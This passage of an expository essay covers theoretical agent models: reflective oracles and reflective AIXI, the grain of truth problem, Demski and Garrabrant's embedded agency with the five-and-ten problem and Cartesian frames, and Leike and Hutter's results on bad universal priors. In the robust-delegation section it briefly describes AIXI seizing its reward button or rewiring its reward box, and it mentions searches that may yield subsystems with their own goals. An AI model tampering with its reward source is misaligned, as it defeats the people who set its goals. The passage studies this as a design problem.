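- Suppose that $1-q$ is greater than 0.5. The first condition then requires the oracle to answer 1 every time, so $q = 1$ and $1-q = 0$, which contradicts the supposition.
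- Suppose that $1-q$ is less than 0.5. The program then outputs 0 with probability greater than 0.5, so the second condition requires the oracle to answer 0 every time. That makes $q = 0$ and $1-q = 1$, another contradiction.

The only remaining possibility is $1-q = 0.5$. Neither condition applies then, so the oracle may answer at random, and it must do so with even odds. The program therefore outputs 1 exactly half the time.

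Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that a single oracle can meet the conditions for all programs at once, which does not follow from one program behaving consistently. An oracle can be described by a table that lists, for every question, the probability that it answers 1. The table determines how all the programs behave when they run with it, and their behaviour determines which answers would have been right. A reflective oracle is a table that this process can return unchanged, and the theorem guarantees that one exists.

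The proof does not provide a way to find the table, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a procedure for doing so. The procedure lists all possible questions. At stage $k$ it proposes answers to the first $k$ questions, with probabilities in multiples of $2^{-k}$, and runs the programs for $k$ steps to check whether any answer breaks the conditions. If it can't extend its answers to the next stage, it goes back and changes an earlier one. There are only finitely many options at each stage, so it revises each early answer only finitely many times.

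The answers therefore eventually settle, so a reflective oracle can be limit-computable. It follows that reflective oracles can't replace halting oracles. They give less information because some of their answers are random.

### A predictor on its own list

Reflective Solomonoff induction uses a reflective oracle in place of a halting oracle. Each hypothesis is now a program that reads the bits so far and outputs the next one, and it can flip coins and query the oracle.

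Some of these programs still run forever on some inputs. Fallenstein and colleagues replace each program $M$ with a program $N$ that queries the oracle about $M$ without running it. $N$ checks whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then flips a coin. On heads, $N$ outputs the oracle's answer (1 for yes, 0 for no). On tails, it repeats the process with a threshold of 0.75 after a yes or 0.25 after a no, halving the interval each time. For a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.7, the answers begin yes, no, yes, yes, no, so $N$ outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 and so on, which adds up to 0.7. $N$ stops at the first head, so it halts with probability 1. If $M$ sometimes runs forever, $N$ still outputs a bit, so it is at least as likely as $M$ to output each bit.

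The predictor then weighs these programs by the evidence by rejecting some of its picks. It picks a program at random, with shorter ones more likely, and works out the probability that this program would have produced the string so far. It keeps the program with that probability, and otherwise picks again. The first program it keeps outputs the next bit. Suppose there are two programs, with weights 0.8 and 0.2, that give the string so far probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4. On each try, the predictor picks and keeps the first with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the second with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The two are therefore equally likely to supply the next bit, as Bayes's rule requires.

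The procedure uses only coin flips, ordinary computation and the oracle. It reads the bits so far and outputs the next one, so it has the form of a hypothesis and belongs on its own list of hypotheses.

Fallenstein and colleagues state a theorem that the predictor's predictions converge to perfect ones in every environment that a program with the oracle can generate. For a random environment, perfect predictions are the true probabilities. A program with the oracle can, for example, query the predictor on every turn and print whichever bit the predictor assigns the lower probability. They remark that someone could do this to a real predictor. The predictor settles on a probability of 0.5. If the printed bits remained certain in advance, the predictor would learn to assign them high probabilities, which contradicts the rule that the program prints the less likely bit. Once the predictor is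 at 0.5, the oracle may answer at random, and the bits become coin flips.

A time-limited predictor also does no better than chance in an environment like this, but that is because it fails to learn a sequence that a slightly slower program could predict perfectly. The reflective predictor has learned all there is to know, since no predictor can do better than chance on a fair coin.

### Reflective AIXI and Nash equilibrium

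MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* says that ordinary AIXI cannot handle a game in which its opponent is another AIXI. The reflective version uses the same kind of hypotheses as the predictor, except that each program reads the history of actions and percepts and outputs the next percept. An environment may therefore contain another reflective AIXI. The agent averages over these environments, giving simpler ones more weight, and plans as AIXI does.

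When it compares actions, it may find that two are exactly equal in value. Ties of this sort are one reason that ordinary AIXI is not limit-computable. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein and colleagues show how an agent can choose without having to detect them. Suppose that actions 1 and 0 have expected utilities $u_1$ and $u_0$, both between 0 and 1. Let $E$ be a program that outputs 1 with probability

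$$\frac{u_1-u_0+1}{2}$$

The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 0.5, and takes the action that matches the answer. If the actions are worth 0.8 and 0.6, the probability is 0.6 and the agent takes action 1. If the actions are worth the same, the probability is exactly 0.5, so the oracle may answer either way without leading the agent to a worse action. Leike and colleagues show that with a suitable oracle, reflective agents' optimal policies are limit-computable, which makes these agents less uncomputable than AIXI in one respect.

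The same question to the oracle lets two agents play against each other. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if the choices match, and the second wins 1 if they differ. Let $g$ and $h$ be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. The first player expects to win $h$ from heads and $1-h$ from tails, so its program $E$ outputs 1, meaning heads, with probability $h$. By the same calculation, the second player's program outputs 1 with probability $1-g$.

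If $h$ were greater than 0.5, the oracle's answer would make the first player choose heads, so $g = 1$. The second player's probability would then be 0, so the oracle's answer would make that player choose tails, giving $h = 0$, a contradiction. If $h$ were less than 0.5, the same steps would give $h = 1$, also a contradiction. So $h$ must be 0.5, and similar reasoning shows that $g$ must be 0.5.

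This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in general, agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle meets its two conditions on the questions they ask. For every equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. If a game has several equilibria, the oracle therefore determines which one they play.

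They also prove a result in the other direction. If a finite set of questions is about programs that consult the oracle only a limited number of times, and only on questions in the set, then there is a corresponding game whose equilibria provide valid answers. With $n$ questions and at most $B$ consultations per run, the game has $n(2B+1)$ players. The game for the contrary program, which asks one question once, therefore has three players.

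Standard game theory starts with a list of players, although real players are physical objects, just as rocks and clouds are. It also assumes that players can randomize. In this model, an opponent is part of the environment, and the randomness comes from the oracle. The commenter on *MIRI's Approach* pointed out that two unbounded agents can't both predict each other by simulation. The agents in this model avoid that problem because each chooses by consulting the oracle and never simulates the other.

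### The grain of truth problem

So far the players know what game they are in and how their opponents work. AIXI was meant to learn such things from experience. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied learning among players who repeat a known game forever. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies and plays the best response to those beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium if each player gives positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use.

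This condition is hard to meet because the other players are also playing best responses to their beliefs, so each player's list of possible strategies must include the best responses to beliefs about that same list. Leike and colleagues give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each turn whether to cooperate or defect. Every strategy on the list cooperates until some fixed turn, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also on the list. If tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added to the list, the best response may no longer be on it.

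Hutter had named finding a large list of this kind as an open problem in 2009. AIXI's own list fails because no environment on it contains AIXI. Reflective oracles provided the first large list that works. It contains every computable strategy, as well as the optimal strategy for each way of weighting the environments by simplicity. A reflective AIXI that meets another therefore assigns some probability to its opponent's actual strategy from the start.

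An agent that gives the truth some probability may still fail to learn to act well when it doesn't know the game. Leike and colleagues show this with Matching Pennies. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while the second always plays heads, so the first wins 2/3 of the rounds and the second wins 1/3. Either could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern. But each starts with a strong belief that any departure from its own routine would lead to a reward of 0 forever. Since both already win some rounds, neither thinks testing this belief is worth the risk, so they never find out that it is false.

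Their remedy is Thompson sampling. The agent picks one environment at random, according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. This makes it try things that a strict maximizer would avoid. In any computable game where all the agents do this, the probability that each is within any chosen margin of its best response approaches 1, even though none of them knew at first that the others existed. But the agents learn only about situations that come up, so they may still respond badly in others.

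This result applies to agents that explore on purpose, which AIXI does not do. It also did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) report in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the 2016 paper had not stated or proved a solution fully correctly. Two of the 2016 paper's three authors, Leike and Taylor, helped write the new one, which proves that players who know the game, see one another's moves and start with beliefs covering the whole reflective list will eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium. The players do not have to explore on purpose, or to know that the others reason in the same way, as the 2016 paper had said they must.

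All the results in the 2025 paper have limit-computable versions. The one for unknown games requires weights that add up to exactly 1, because an agent can't pick an environment at random if some of the probability is missing. The usual simplicity weights add up to less than 1, so they would need adjusting.

Earlier theorems had suggested that this kind of solution was impossible. One, by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, uses Matching Pennies, in which a rational player randomizes only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to it. If someone changes the payoffs by tiny random amounts, an exact tie has probability zero. The players then stop randomizing, and they either fail to predict each other or pass up a sure win. Wyeth and colleagues reply that changing the payoffs by arbitrary real numbers takes the game off their list, and that the oracle can make the two values exactly equal.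 It can do so because it determines how to fill in the outputs of programs that never stop, and those programs carry some weight in every player's beliefs. This answer is valid, but it makes the result depend on an oracle that can adjust beliefs with perfect precision.

### What the repair leaves alone

Other agents are now part of the world, but each agent still models its own actions as inputs from outside that world. In Leike and colleagues' definitions, as in Hutter's, an environment takes in a history and an action and returns a percept. *Reflective Oracles* places the agent's program inside a model of the world, but Fallenstein and colleagues assume that someone has also supplied a description of what would happen if the agent acted differently. Their example is a robot that predicts what would follow if its decision component sent a different output signal. *Formalizing Two Problems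 of Realistic World-Models* treats this choice of signal as part of the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls agents that treat their own actions as outside inputs "decoupled", and credits reflective oracles with solving the grain of truth problem for them.

A reflective AIXI would therefore do no better in Soares's games. Omega would still inspect registers that the agent cannot fill. The thermometer game depends on how hot the machine gets, but a reflective oracle reports only how likely a program is to produce each output. The repair handles worlds that respond to what an agent would do, but not worlds that respond to how the agent computes its choice.

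The change may make one of the problems Bensinger raised slightly worse. As Wyeth pointed out, ordinary AIXI considers some histories that end. In the reflective version, the oracle supplies further output wherever a program would have stopped printing, so every hypothesis predicts that percepts will continue forever. The agent therefore can't represent its own end as a lack of experience.

Any real agent also differs from an agent as powerful as its world, because it is smaller than its world. MIRI's later survey *Embedded World-Models* still lists the grain of truth problem among those that embedded agents raise, and observes that "An agent can't fit inside its own head." The oracle avoids this difficulty by answering questions about an agent of any size in a single step.

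No such oracle exists in the real world. The limit-computable versions bring the theory a little closer to something a machine could approximate. But the players also have to share one oracle, and two machines that stopped their approximations at different stages could get different answers. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify assuming a shared oracle for people in general. They suggest, more speculatively, that the assumption might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

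Fallenstein acknowledged the missing oracle when presenting the work in July 2015. In the slides, Fallenstein introduces Solomonoff induction and AIXI as the closest thing to a definition of optimal learning in the real world, but calls their inability to model equally powerful systems "a pretty fundamental flaw". Fallenstein also describes them as definitions of perfect predictors and agents that are "not exactly right, but a large step forward". Fallenstein and colleagues offer the reflective versions as a step towards a theory of how very intelligent systems reason about one another. Without an oracle, real systems that predict other predictors will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts, including the output of a program they can read in full.

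## What part does AIXI play in Demski and Garrabrant's account of embedded agency?

A reflective AIXI can share a world with its equals, but its actions still enter that world from outside. *Embedded Agency* focuses on agents that act from within their world. Demski and Garrabrant first released it in 2018 as a long post and a shorter hand-drawn series, turned it into a paper early in 2019, and substantially revised every version in August 2020. In *Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"*, Demski explains that the old version often gestured at an idea without really explaining it. The reading list follows the order of the text and begins with Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

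### Alexei and Emmy

Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that takes button presses and outputs pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He may not know which game it is, but for any game he knows what each button would do. He never has to think about himself. He might press a button to find out which game he is playing, but never to change how he thinks, and he can treat himself as something indivisible that nothing in the game can alter.

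Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Her choice is part of that world, and since she will make only one, it is unclear what it means for that choice to be better than the others. The world is bigger than she is, so she can't store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it, let alone start with all of them and discard the wrong ones. She can improve herself, but she may damage her goals in the process. She is also made of the same material as everything around her, and while working on a problem she may create a process inside herself that works against her.

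Demski and Garrabrant then give Hutter's one-line formula for AIXI as the theory of agents like Alexei, but they have no formula for Emmy. In the AIXI formula, the actions are Alexei's button presses, the percepts are what appears on the screen, and the sum over programs covers all the games he might be playing, but no term stands for Alexei himself.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they have set AIXI up as "a bit of a foil", but add that it can also serve as inspiration. AIXI makes them feel that they really understand how Alexei works, and they want to understand Emmy in the same way. It is a useful foil because it has none of Emmy's difficulties, which makes them easier to see. It also sets the standard for a solution. A reader can see from the formula why Alexei tries an unfamiliar button, since it lets later actions depend on earlier percepts, and a theory of Emmy should answer questions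 about her just as directly.

This standard is looser than the one Soares set in 2015, when he expected any proposal to supply a set of worlds, a score and a set of weights. Checking whether a theory meets the looser standard is harder, since people can feel that they understand something when they don't. But the standard allows for a theory of Emmy that looks nothing like Hutter's.

### Four marks and four problems

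Demski and Garrabrant list four properties of an embedded agent, none of which AIXI has. They use these properties to divide the study of embedded agency into four research problems.

| An embedded agent | AIXI | Research problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| has no well-defined input and output channels | exchanges actions and percepts with its environment through fixed channels | Decision theory: how to choose when the world is not a function of one's actions |
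| is smaller than its environment | is larger than any environment it considers | Embedded world-models: how to model a world that doesn't fit in one's head |
| can reason about itself and improve itself | reasons about its environment and always follows the same formula | Robust delegation: how to build a more capable successor that keeps one's goals |
| consists of parts like those of its environment | is uncomputable, while its environments are computable | Subsystem alignment: how to keep one's own parts from working against each other |

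The rows are only a rough guide. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the marks are "very entangled with each other" and that the problems are all parts of one problem. For example, robust delegation also depends on size, because an agent much smaller than the world may need a better successor.

AIXI comes up most often in Demski and Garrabrant's discussion of world-models. They say it is misleading to describe AIXI as assuming that the world is computable, because Solomonoff induction never predicts much worse than any computable predictor. In their view, AIXI assumes only that every possible algorithm is computable. This is a more generous reading than that of Soares, who objected that the prior rules out an uncomputable universe.

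The guarantee covers AIXI's predictions but not its actions. Demski and Garrabrant knew of two results about actions, and both require the true environment to be on AIXI's list. The first is that AIXI gets the highest possible expected reward if the true environment is drawn at random using Solomonoff's weights, which follows almost directly from AIXI's definition. The second is about a version of AIXI that explores by Thompson sampling. Nobody knew whether AIXI would act well in an environment that is not on its list.

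Demski and Garrabrant expect some readers to object that nobody could ever run AIXI, and they compare this to a programmer complaining that a theorist's model is too slow to use. The theorist answers that the model is meant to explain something that also matters for programs people can run. Demski and Garrabrant side with the theorist, but they add that the feature that makes a model impossible to run sometimes also makes it too unlike what it is meant to explain. People can learn from AIXI about agents whose list of hypotheses is roughly good enough, but Emmy, their example of an embedded agent, also faces problems that are "different in kind".

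One of these problems arises when the world an agent is modeling can respond to the agent's model by making it wrong. Observing the world more carefully doesn't help, because each new model changes how the world behaves. Demski and Garrabrant credit reflective oracles with resolving such paradoxes by randomizing, but note that agents using them still need unlimited processing power, as AIXI does. They also describe logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, as an early attempt at an analogue of Solomonoff induction.

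Demski and Garrabrant write, in discussing naturalized induction, that AIXI treats its environment as if it had a slot for the agent. They consider an alternative close to Bensinger's bridge hypotheses, which link an agent's experience to the physical world. They doubt that this is the right structure, which they say is "certainly not how we imagine babies learning".

In the part on robust delegation, Demski and Garrabrant describe AIXI as having a reward button, which it would try to seize. They present an alternative from Daniel Dewey, who wrote about how artificial agents could learn what to value. In both designs, a box issues the rewards. AIXI predicts what the box will put out after each plan, so it rates a plan to rewire the box highly. Dewey's agent runs the predicted outcome of each plan through the box as it is now, which gives no credit for rewiring. This removes the incentive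 to rewire the box, although somebody still has to build one that rewards the right things. AIXI serves here only as an example of an agent that maximizes reward, and the argument doesn't depend on whether the agent is inside its world.

The discussion of subsystem alignment never mentions AIXI or Solomonoff induction. It covers searches through so many possibilities that they may turn up something with its own goals. In a simplified case, an engineer wants a program that prints only 1s, and can test programs but not read their code. Among programs of length $L$ that eventually print a 0, the longest delay before the first 0 grows faster than any computable function of $L$, so the engineer can't test for long enough to be sure that a program will never print a 0. Shorter programs are somewhat safer because they have less room for a hidden exception.

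Solomonoff's weights also favour short programs, but Demski and Garrabrant don't make this comparison or mention that AIXI searches a list of programs rich enough to contain agents. AIXI may share this problem with Emmy, so it would have worked differently as a foil here.

### The five-and-ten problem

A choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill shows most clearly what AIXI gains from being separate from the world. The agent wants only money and knows everything about the situation. AIXI models the world as a function from actions to outcomes, so it can try both bills in the model, as it did with the two buttons, and take the $10.

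Emmy has to treat her choice as a fact about the world, and if she knows herself well enough, she knows what she will choose. Suppose that she is certain she will take the $10. To find out what the $5 is worth, she could use the standard formula for conditional probability, where $A$ means that she takes the $5 and $B$ means that she ends up with $5:

$$P(B\mid A)=\frac{P(B\ \&\ A)}{P(A)}=\frac{0}{0}$$

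She gives $A$ a probability of zero, so the formula has no answer.

An agent that reasons by logical proof faces a stranger problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe two short programs, an agent $A$ and a universe $U$, that can refer to each other's source code. The universe returns 10 if the agent returns 10, and 5 if the agent returns 5. The agent spends some time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I return 5 the universe returns $x$, and if I return 10 the universe returns $y$", with $x$ greater than $y$. If it finds one, it returns 5, and otherwise it returns 10. If the agent searches for long enough, the search always succeeds and the agent returns 5, even though 10 is the better choice.

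The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. If a system can prove that a proof of some sentence $P$ would make $P$ true, then it can prove $P$. Let $P$ be this sentence:

$$[A()=5 \rightarrow U()=5]\ \&\ [A()=10 \rightarrow U()=0]$$

1. Suppose that there is a proof of $P$. An agent that searches for long enough will find it, and since 5 is more than 0, the agent will return 5.
2. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
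3. The agent doesn't return 10. In standard logic, an "if" sentence with a false condition is true whatever follows it, so the second half of $P$ is true as well.
4. A proof of $P$ would therefore make $P$ true. The agent's own system can prove this by following the same steps, so by Löb's theorem it can prove $P$.

The agent finds this proof and takes the $5. It has correctly proved that if it takes the $10 it will get nothing, but this is true only because it does not take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a "spurious proof". Giving the agent more time to think does not help, because it fails only when it has enough time to find the proof.

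Demski and Garrabrant admit to cheating slightly, because this agent takes the $10 only by default. A fairer agent would search for any proof about what its two actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and then take whichever action has the better outcome according to the proof. In the simple universe it takes the $10, because the genuine proof is very short. But if someone replaces the universe with a program that provably does the same thing in a much more complicated way, the genuine proof becomes long while a spurious one stays short, and the agent may find the spurious one first.

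Demski and Garrabrant argue that a real machine doesn't escape the problem just because it can't be certain what its hardware will do. They describe an agent that almost always takes the left path, and could take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. When this agent imagines going right, it imagines its circuits being damaged, with all the other bad results that would bring. The probabilities are well defined, but they are useless for judging the path. If the agent always goes left for this reason, it is making a mistake.

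The agent could also take each action at random now and then to learn what each one does. This often works if the agent can't predict when it is about to experiment. But suppose it applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A theft committed as a rare random experiment might benefit the agent, because the interviewer may be unable to foresee it or may not think a single lapse worth punishing. The interviewer wouldn't hire an agent that stole habitually, so the experiment would mislead the agent about the consequences of making theft a habit.

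Demski and Garrabrant chose the example because people find it easy and nobody can explain exactly how they do it, not because they expect future machines to pick up the smaller bill. They also note that the difficulty disappears when the problem is viewed from outside, since whoever poses it can try one agent, see it fail, and put in another. But that person must already have divided the universe into an agent and a world with an agent-shaped hole in it, "which is most of the work!" Hutter makes that division in his definitions, whereas Emmy would have to make it herself, and if the world also contains copies of her, it has several holes of about the same shape.

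In one of their games, the right choice depends on what the agent would have done if it had seen something else. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states the probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If the card is low, she can show it and lose nothing. But Bob is good at reasoning about Alice. If she is the kind of player who shows low cards, he will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose $1 on high cards and 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob can only answer 0.5, and she loses 25 cents every time.

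An AIXI in Alice's place that had learned the rules would show the low card, because that is the best action once it has seen the card. The programs on its list receive only the actions it takes, so none of them can respond to what it would have done with a high card. Because AIXI is separate from its environment, it has a function from actions to outcomes. That makes the choice between the two bills easy, but it isn't enough for the card game, where Bob's answer depends on Alice's whole strategy.

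### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant later looked for a way to keep the division between agent and world without treating it as a basic fact. In slides for a talk, Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, defines a frame over a set $W$ of possible worlds as

$$C=(A,E,\cdot),\qquad \cdot: A\times E\to W$$

Here $A$ is the set of options open to the agent, $E$ is the set of possible environments, and the dot is a rule that gives the resulting world for each combination of the two. A frame is easiest to picture as a table. In Garrabrant's example, an agent that knows the weather decides whether to carry an umbrella:

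| | Rain | Sun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always carry it | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Never carry it | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only in sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

The definition doesn't mention inputs or outputs, but the table provides substitutes for both. An agent *controls* a fact if one of its options makes the fact true in every environment and another makes it false in every environment. This agent controls whether it has an umbrella. An agent *observes* a fact if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that matches the first in worlds where the fact is true and the second in worlds where it is false. This agent observes whether it is raining. If the table had only its first two rows, the agent would still control whether it has an umbrella but would no longer observe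 the rain.

No agent can both control and observe the same fact, as long as there is at least one possible environment. Suppose an agent controls whether a light is on. In any environment, one option leaves the light on and another leaves it off. To observe the light as well, the agent would need an option that acts like the second option if the light is on and like the first if the light is off. No option can do that, because whichever state it led to, it would have to lead to the other.

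Garrabrant adds a third environment to the umbrella example, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born and the agent controls nothing. Every row now includes the meteor world, so no option guarantees that the agent has an umbrella. The agent can still guarantee that it has one if there is no meteor. AIXI's formula does not include a world like this, because every environment on its list receives AIXI's actions.

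The same set of worlds can have many frames. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, a paper for philosophers, use the example of a team. If the whole team is the agent, its options are combinations of what its members do. If one player is the agent, the teammates' choices become part of the environment. They also describe a driver who can take a seaside road, a highway or a country road, and who becomes a smaller agent in the same environment by giving up the country road. Someone studying Emmy and her copy could therefore describe them as one agent or two, and compare the descriptions exactly.

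Garrabrant's slides name three "conceptual parents" of the idea. The first is "Hutter's Cybernetic Agent Model", and the others are game theory and Judea Pearl's work on causality. In Hutter's model, an agent and an environment exchange actions and percepts in a loop. AIXI is one agent that fits this model, which Garrabrant wanted frames to replace. The paper for philosophers starts from the tables of acts and states that decision theorists use, and its main text never mentions AIXI or Hutter.

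Frames therefore derive from Hutter's loop, but they have little in common with AIXI beyond the division into agent and environment. A frame has no turns, no rewards, no list of programs, no preference for simple worlds and no probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding probabilities to later work, so that the theory could describe an agent that maximizes expected utility, as AIXI's formula does in one line.

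The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, summarizes *Embedded Agency* as showing that there is no sharp line between an agent and its environment, and presents Cartesian frames as an alternative formalism. These frames are better suited to comparing different ways of drawing that line than to helping Emmy choose. A frame for the five-and-ten problem would have one row for each bill, and whoever wrote it would have to fill in what happens if she takes the $5, which is the information she lacked. Garrabrant and colleagues say that an agent's free choice among its options is the framework's most basic building block.

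Their example of Newcomb's problem has the same feature. In this puzzle, a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box and leave a second one behind. The table has an entry for an agent that takes both boxes and finds the closed one full, even though this can't happen if the predictor never makes mistakes.

Garrabrant's next project moved further from Hutter's model than Cartesian frames, which still started from an agent's choice. The AXRP interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) introduces the project with a game of chess, where each player's move depends on a guess about the other's next move. The project aimed to describe such dependencies without taking belief or agency as basic notions.

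### Did the contrast with AIXI narrow the list?

A list of problems based on one model's shortcomings may omit problems that the model doesn't bring to mind. Demski and Garrabrant give some reason to think theirs avoided this. They call their problems largely a "refactoring" of Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda, and say that both lists came from asking which aspects of real-world optimization were most confusing. On this account, they used AIXI to arrange and explain a list that mostly existed already. But Soares and Fallenstein had taken Hutter's and Solomonoff's work as a model for part of their agenda, so AIXI may have influenced the list earlier.

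The problems on the list also fit the contrast only loosely, because Alexei would face some of them too, including the one about finding diamond in a model of the world. He would also face Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they optimize for it. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, a team picks basketball players by height alone and gets players who are worse than their height suggested. This would happen just as easily if the team's manager were outside the world.

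Demski and Garrabrant discuss limits on processing power at length, but they list no problem about the side effects of thinking. These side effects are one of the sharpest known differences between AIXI and a physical agent. In Soares's thermometer game, for example, an agent loses its prizes because its computer gets hot. If Demski and Garrabrant had derived their list directly from AIXI's failures, it should have included this problem.

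AIXI's influence is easier to see in the form of the problems. AIXI has a function to maximize, a complete list of hypotheses, a fixed goal and no parts that could conflict. Each of the four problems is how an agent can manage without one of these, or with a weaker version of it. Demski and Garrabrant consider optimization clearly an important part of agency, and they don't ask whether some embedded agents might be better described in other terms. Someone who started from living things might have asked first how an agent survives, which is a problem AIXI never faces.

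A reader of *Embedded World-Models*, the part of MIRI's series on how agents can model a world bigger than themselves, argued that AIXI was also the wrong inspiration. The reader wrote that ideal theories like AIXI take a set of strategies that real agents could follow and recommend searching the whole set for the best one, but that this search is not itself in the set. Any averaging over hypotheses that a real machine can do is already part of one of the practical strategies, so the ideal describes only the extra benefit of doing what no machine can do. The reader concluded that a theory like this for embedded agents "is not a thing that we can reasonably want".

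The reader also rejected the idea that good agents approximate the ideal. One could define ideal chess as consulting every possible player and weighting their advice by past results. A strong player's moves would resemble the ones this method chose, but the player is not consulting anyone, even approximately.

One reply was that an engineer can start from an ideal and add assumptions until the problem becomes manageable. If the resulting system misbehaves, the engineer can look for the fault among those assumptions. Another commenter pointed out that a decent way to play chess is to search a few moves ahead and then estimate who is winning, which is a shortened version of the perfect search. The first reader answered that many infinite series add up to π, but some give a good value after a few terms while others give a poor one. Since they all approximate π, that fact can't explain why some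 do it better.

The reader is right that calling a program an approximation of AIXI does not explain why it works well. But the chess example shows that an ideal can suggest a useful program even when it can't show that the program is good. Demski and Garrabrant also wanted to understand how an agent inside its world can choose at all, rather than to find a recipe, and the five-and-ten problem would be just as puzzling if nobody ever tried to approximate AIXI. The reader expected a theory that could guide embedded agents to be "a very different sort of thing" from existing ideals. Demski and Garrabrant had little reason to deny this, since they had no formula for Emmy.

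## Did the critics grant AIXI too much, or too little?

Demski and Garrabrant treated AIXI as a good model of an agent outside its world and as a contrast to an agent inside its world. Soares had judged it similarly in January 2015, when he wrote that AIXI solves Hutter's problem apart from minor quibbles, but that real agents face a different problem. Hutter and his collaborators have used theorems to test both parts of this judgement. One result that counts against the praise dates from more than four years before Soares wrote.

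### The choice of machine

AIXI gives longer programs less weight, but a program's length depends on the programming language. Hutter's formula allows any universal Turing machine to serve as that language. The choice hardly matters for prediction. A program for one machine will run on another if it starts with a translator, so changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to each program. If the shortest program for a sequence grows from 100 bits to 150, the limit on the predictor's total squared error rises from 35 to 52, but the predictor still learns the sequence.

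Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that AIXI has no such protection. Their main example starts from any computable policy, however foolish, where a policy is a rule that fixes an action for every history. It adds a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. They construct a universal machine that gives this punishing world a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture of all worlds a weight of $\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small.

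As long as the agent obeys, the punishing world and the ordinary mixture make the same predictions, so no percept can change their relative weights. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the punishing world keeps about 91% of the weight and the ordinary mixture about 9%. Total reward can't exceed 1, so AIXI can expect at most about 0.09 from breaking the rule. It therefore obeys as long as it expects to earn more than 0.1 by doing so. AIXI's reasoning is sound, since obeying is the best policy given its weights. A belief of this kind also trapped the two players of Matching Pennies.

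Suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the rule gets only every third bit right. An AIXI with this prior earns 1/3 per turn, while an agent that guesses by coin flip earns 1/2. AIXI does learn to predict if it looks only one turn ahead, because the threat of a bad future then doesn't affect its choices.

A second construction makes AIXI indifferent. In the two-button example with one press left, it uses a new machine that reads one extra bit at the start of each program and swaps the buttons if that bit is 1. The 3-bit program that gives a reward of 1 for pressing A becomes two 4-bit programs, one giving that reward for A and the other for B. The 5-bit program that gives a reward of 3 for pressing B likewise becomes two 6-bit programs, one for each button. Each button is now worth 1/16 + 3/64, or 7/64, so AIXI has no reason to prefer either. For an agent that lives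 $m$ turns, the machine reads $m$ extra bits, and every policy ties for best. Leike and Hutter admit that this machine is unnatural, because it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer and works only for a particular lifetime. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, adds a prior that stops AIXItl from taking any action.

An obvious defence is to accept a machine only if it and some standard machine can each run the other's programs with a short translator. This excludes the indifferent machine for any long-lived agent, but it does little against the punishing one. According to Leike and Hutter's figures, the punishing machine can run the standard machine's programs with about $-\log_2\varepsilon$ extra bits, which is 7 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The translator in the other direction has to include the rule, but a rule such as "do nothing" is very short.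 Somebody also still has to choose the standard machine.

### Optimal by what standard?

AIXI's top Legg-Hutter score also depends on the measure using the same universal machine as AIXI. If the machines differ, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum for any agent. For a given AIXI, Leike and Hutter also construct a measure that puts nearly all its weight on a world where AIXI's first action leads to no reward ever, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward. AIXI then scores almost 0, while any agent that starts differently scores almost 1. With a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing gets nearly the top score.

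Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property if the environments include all the computable ones. Even an agent that always presses B has it. A policy that did better in some environment would have to act differently at some point. But some computable environment reproduces the history up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that presses B and nothing to any other, so the policy that acted differently does worse there.

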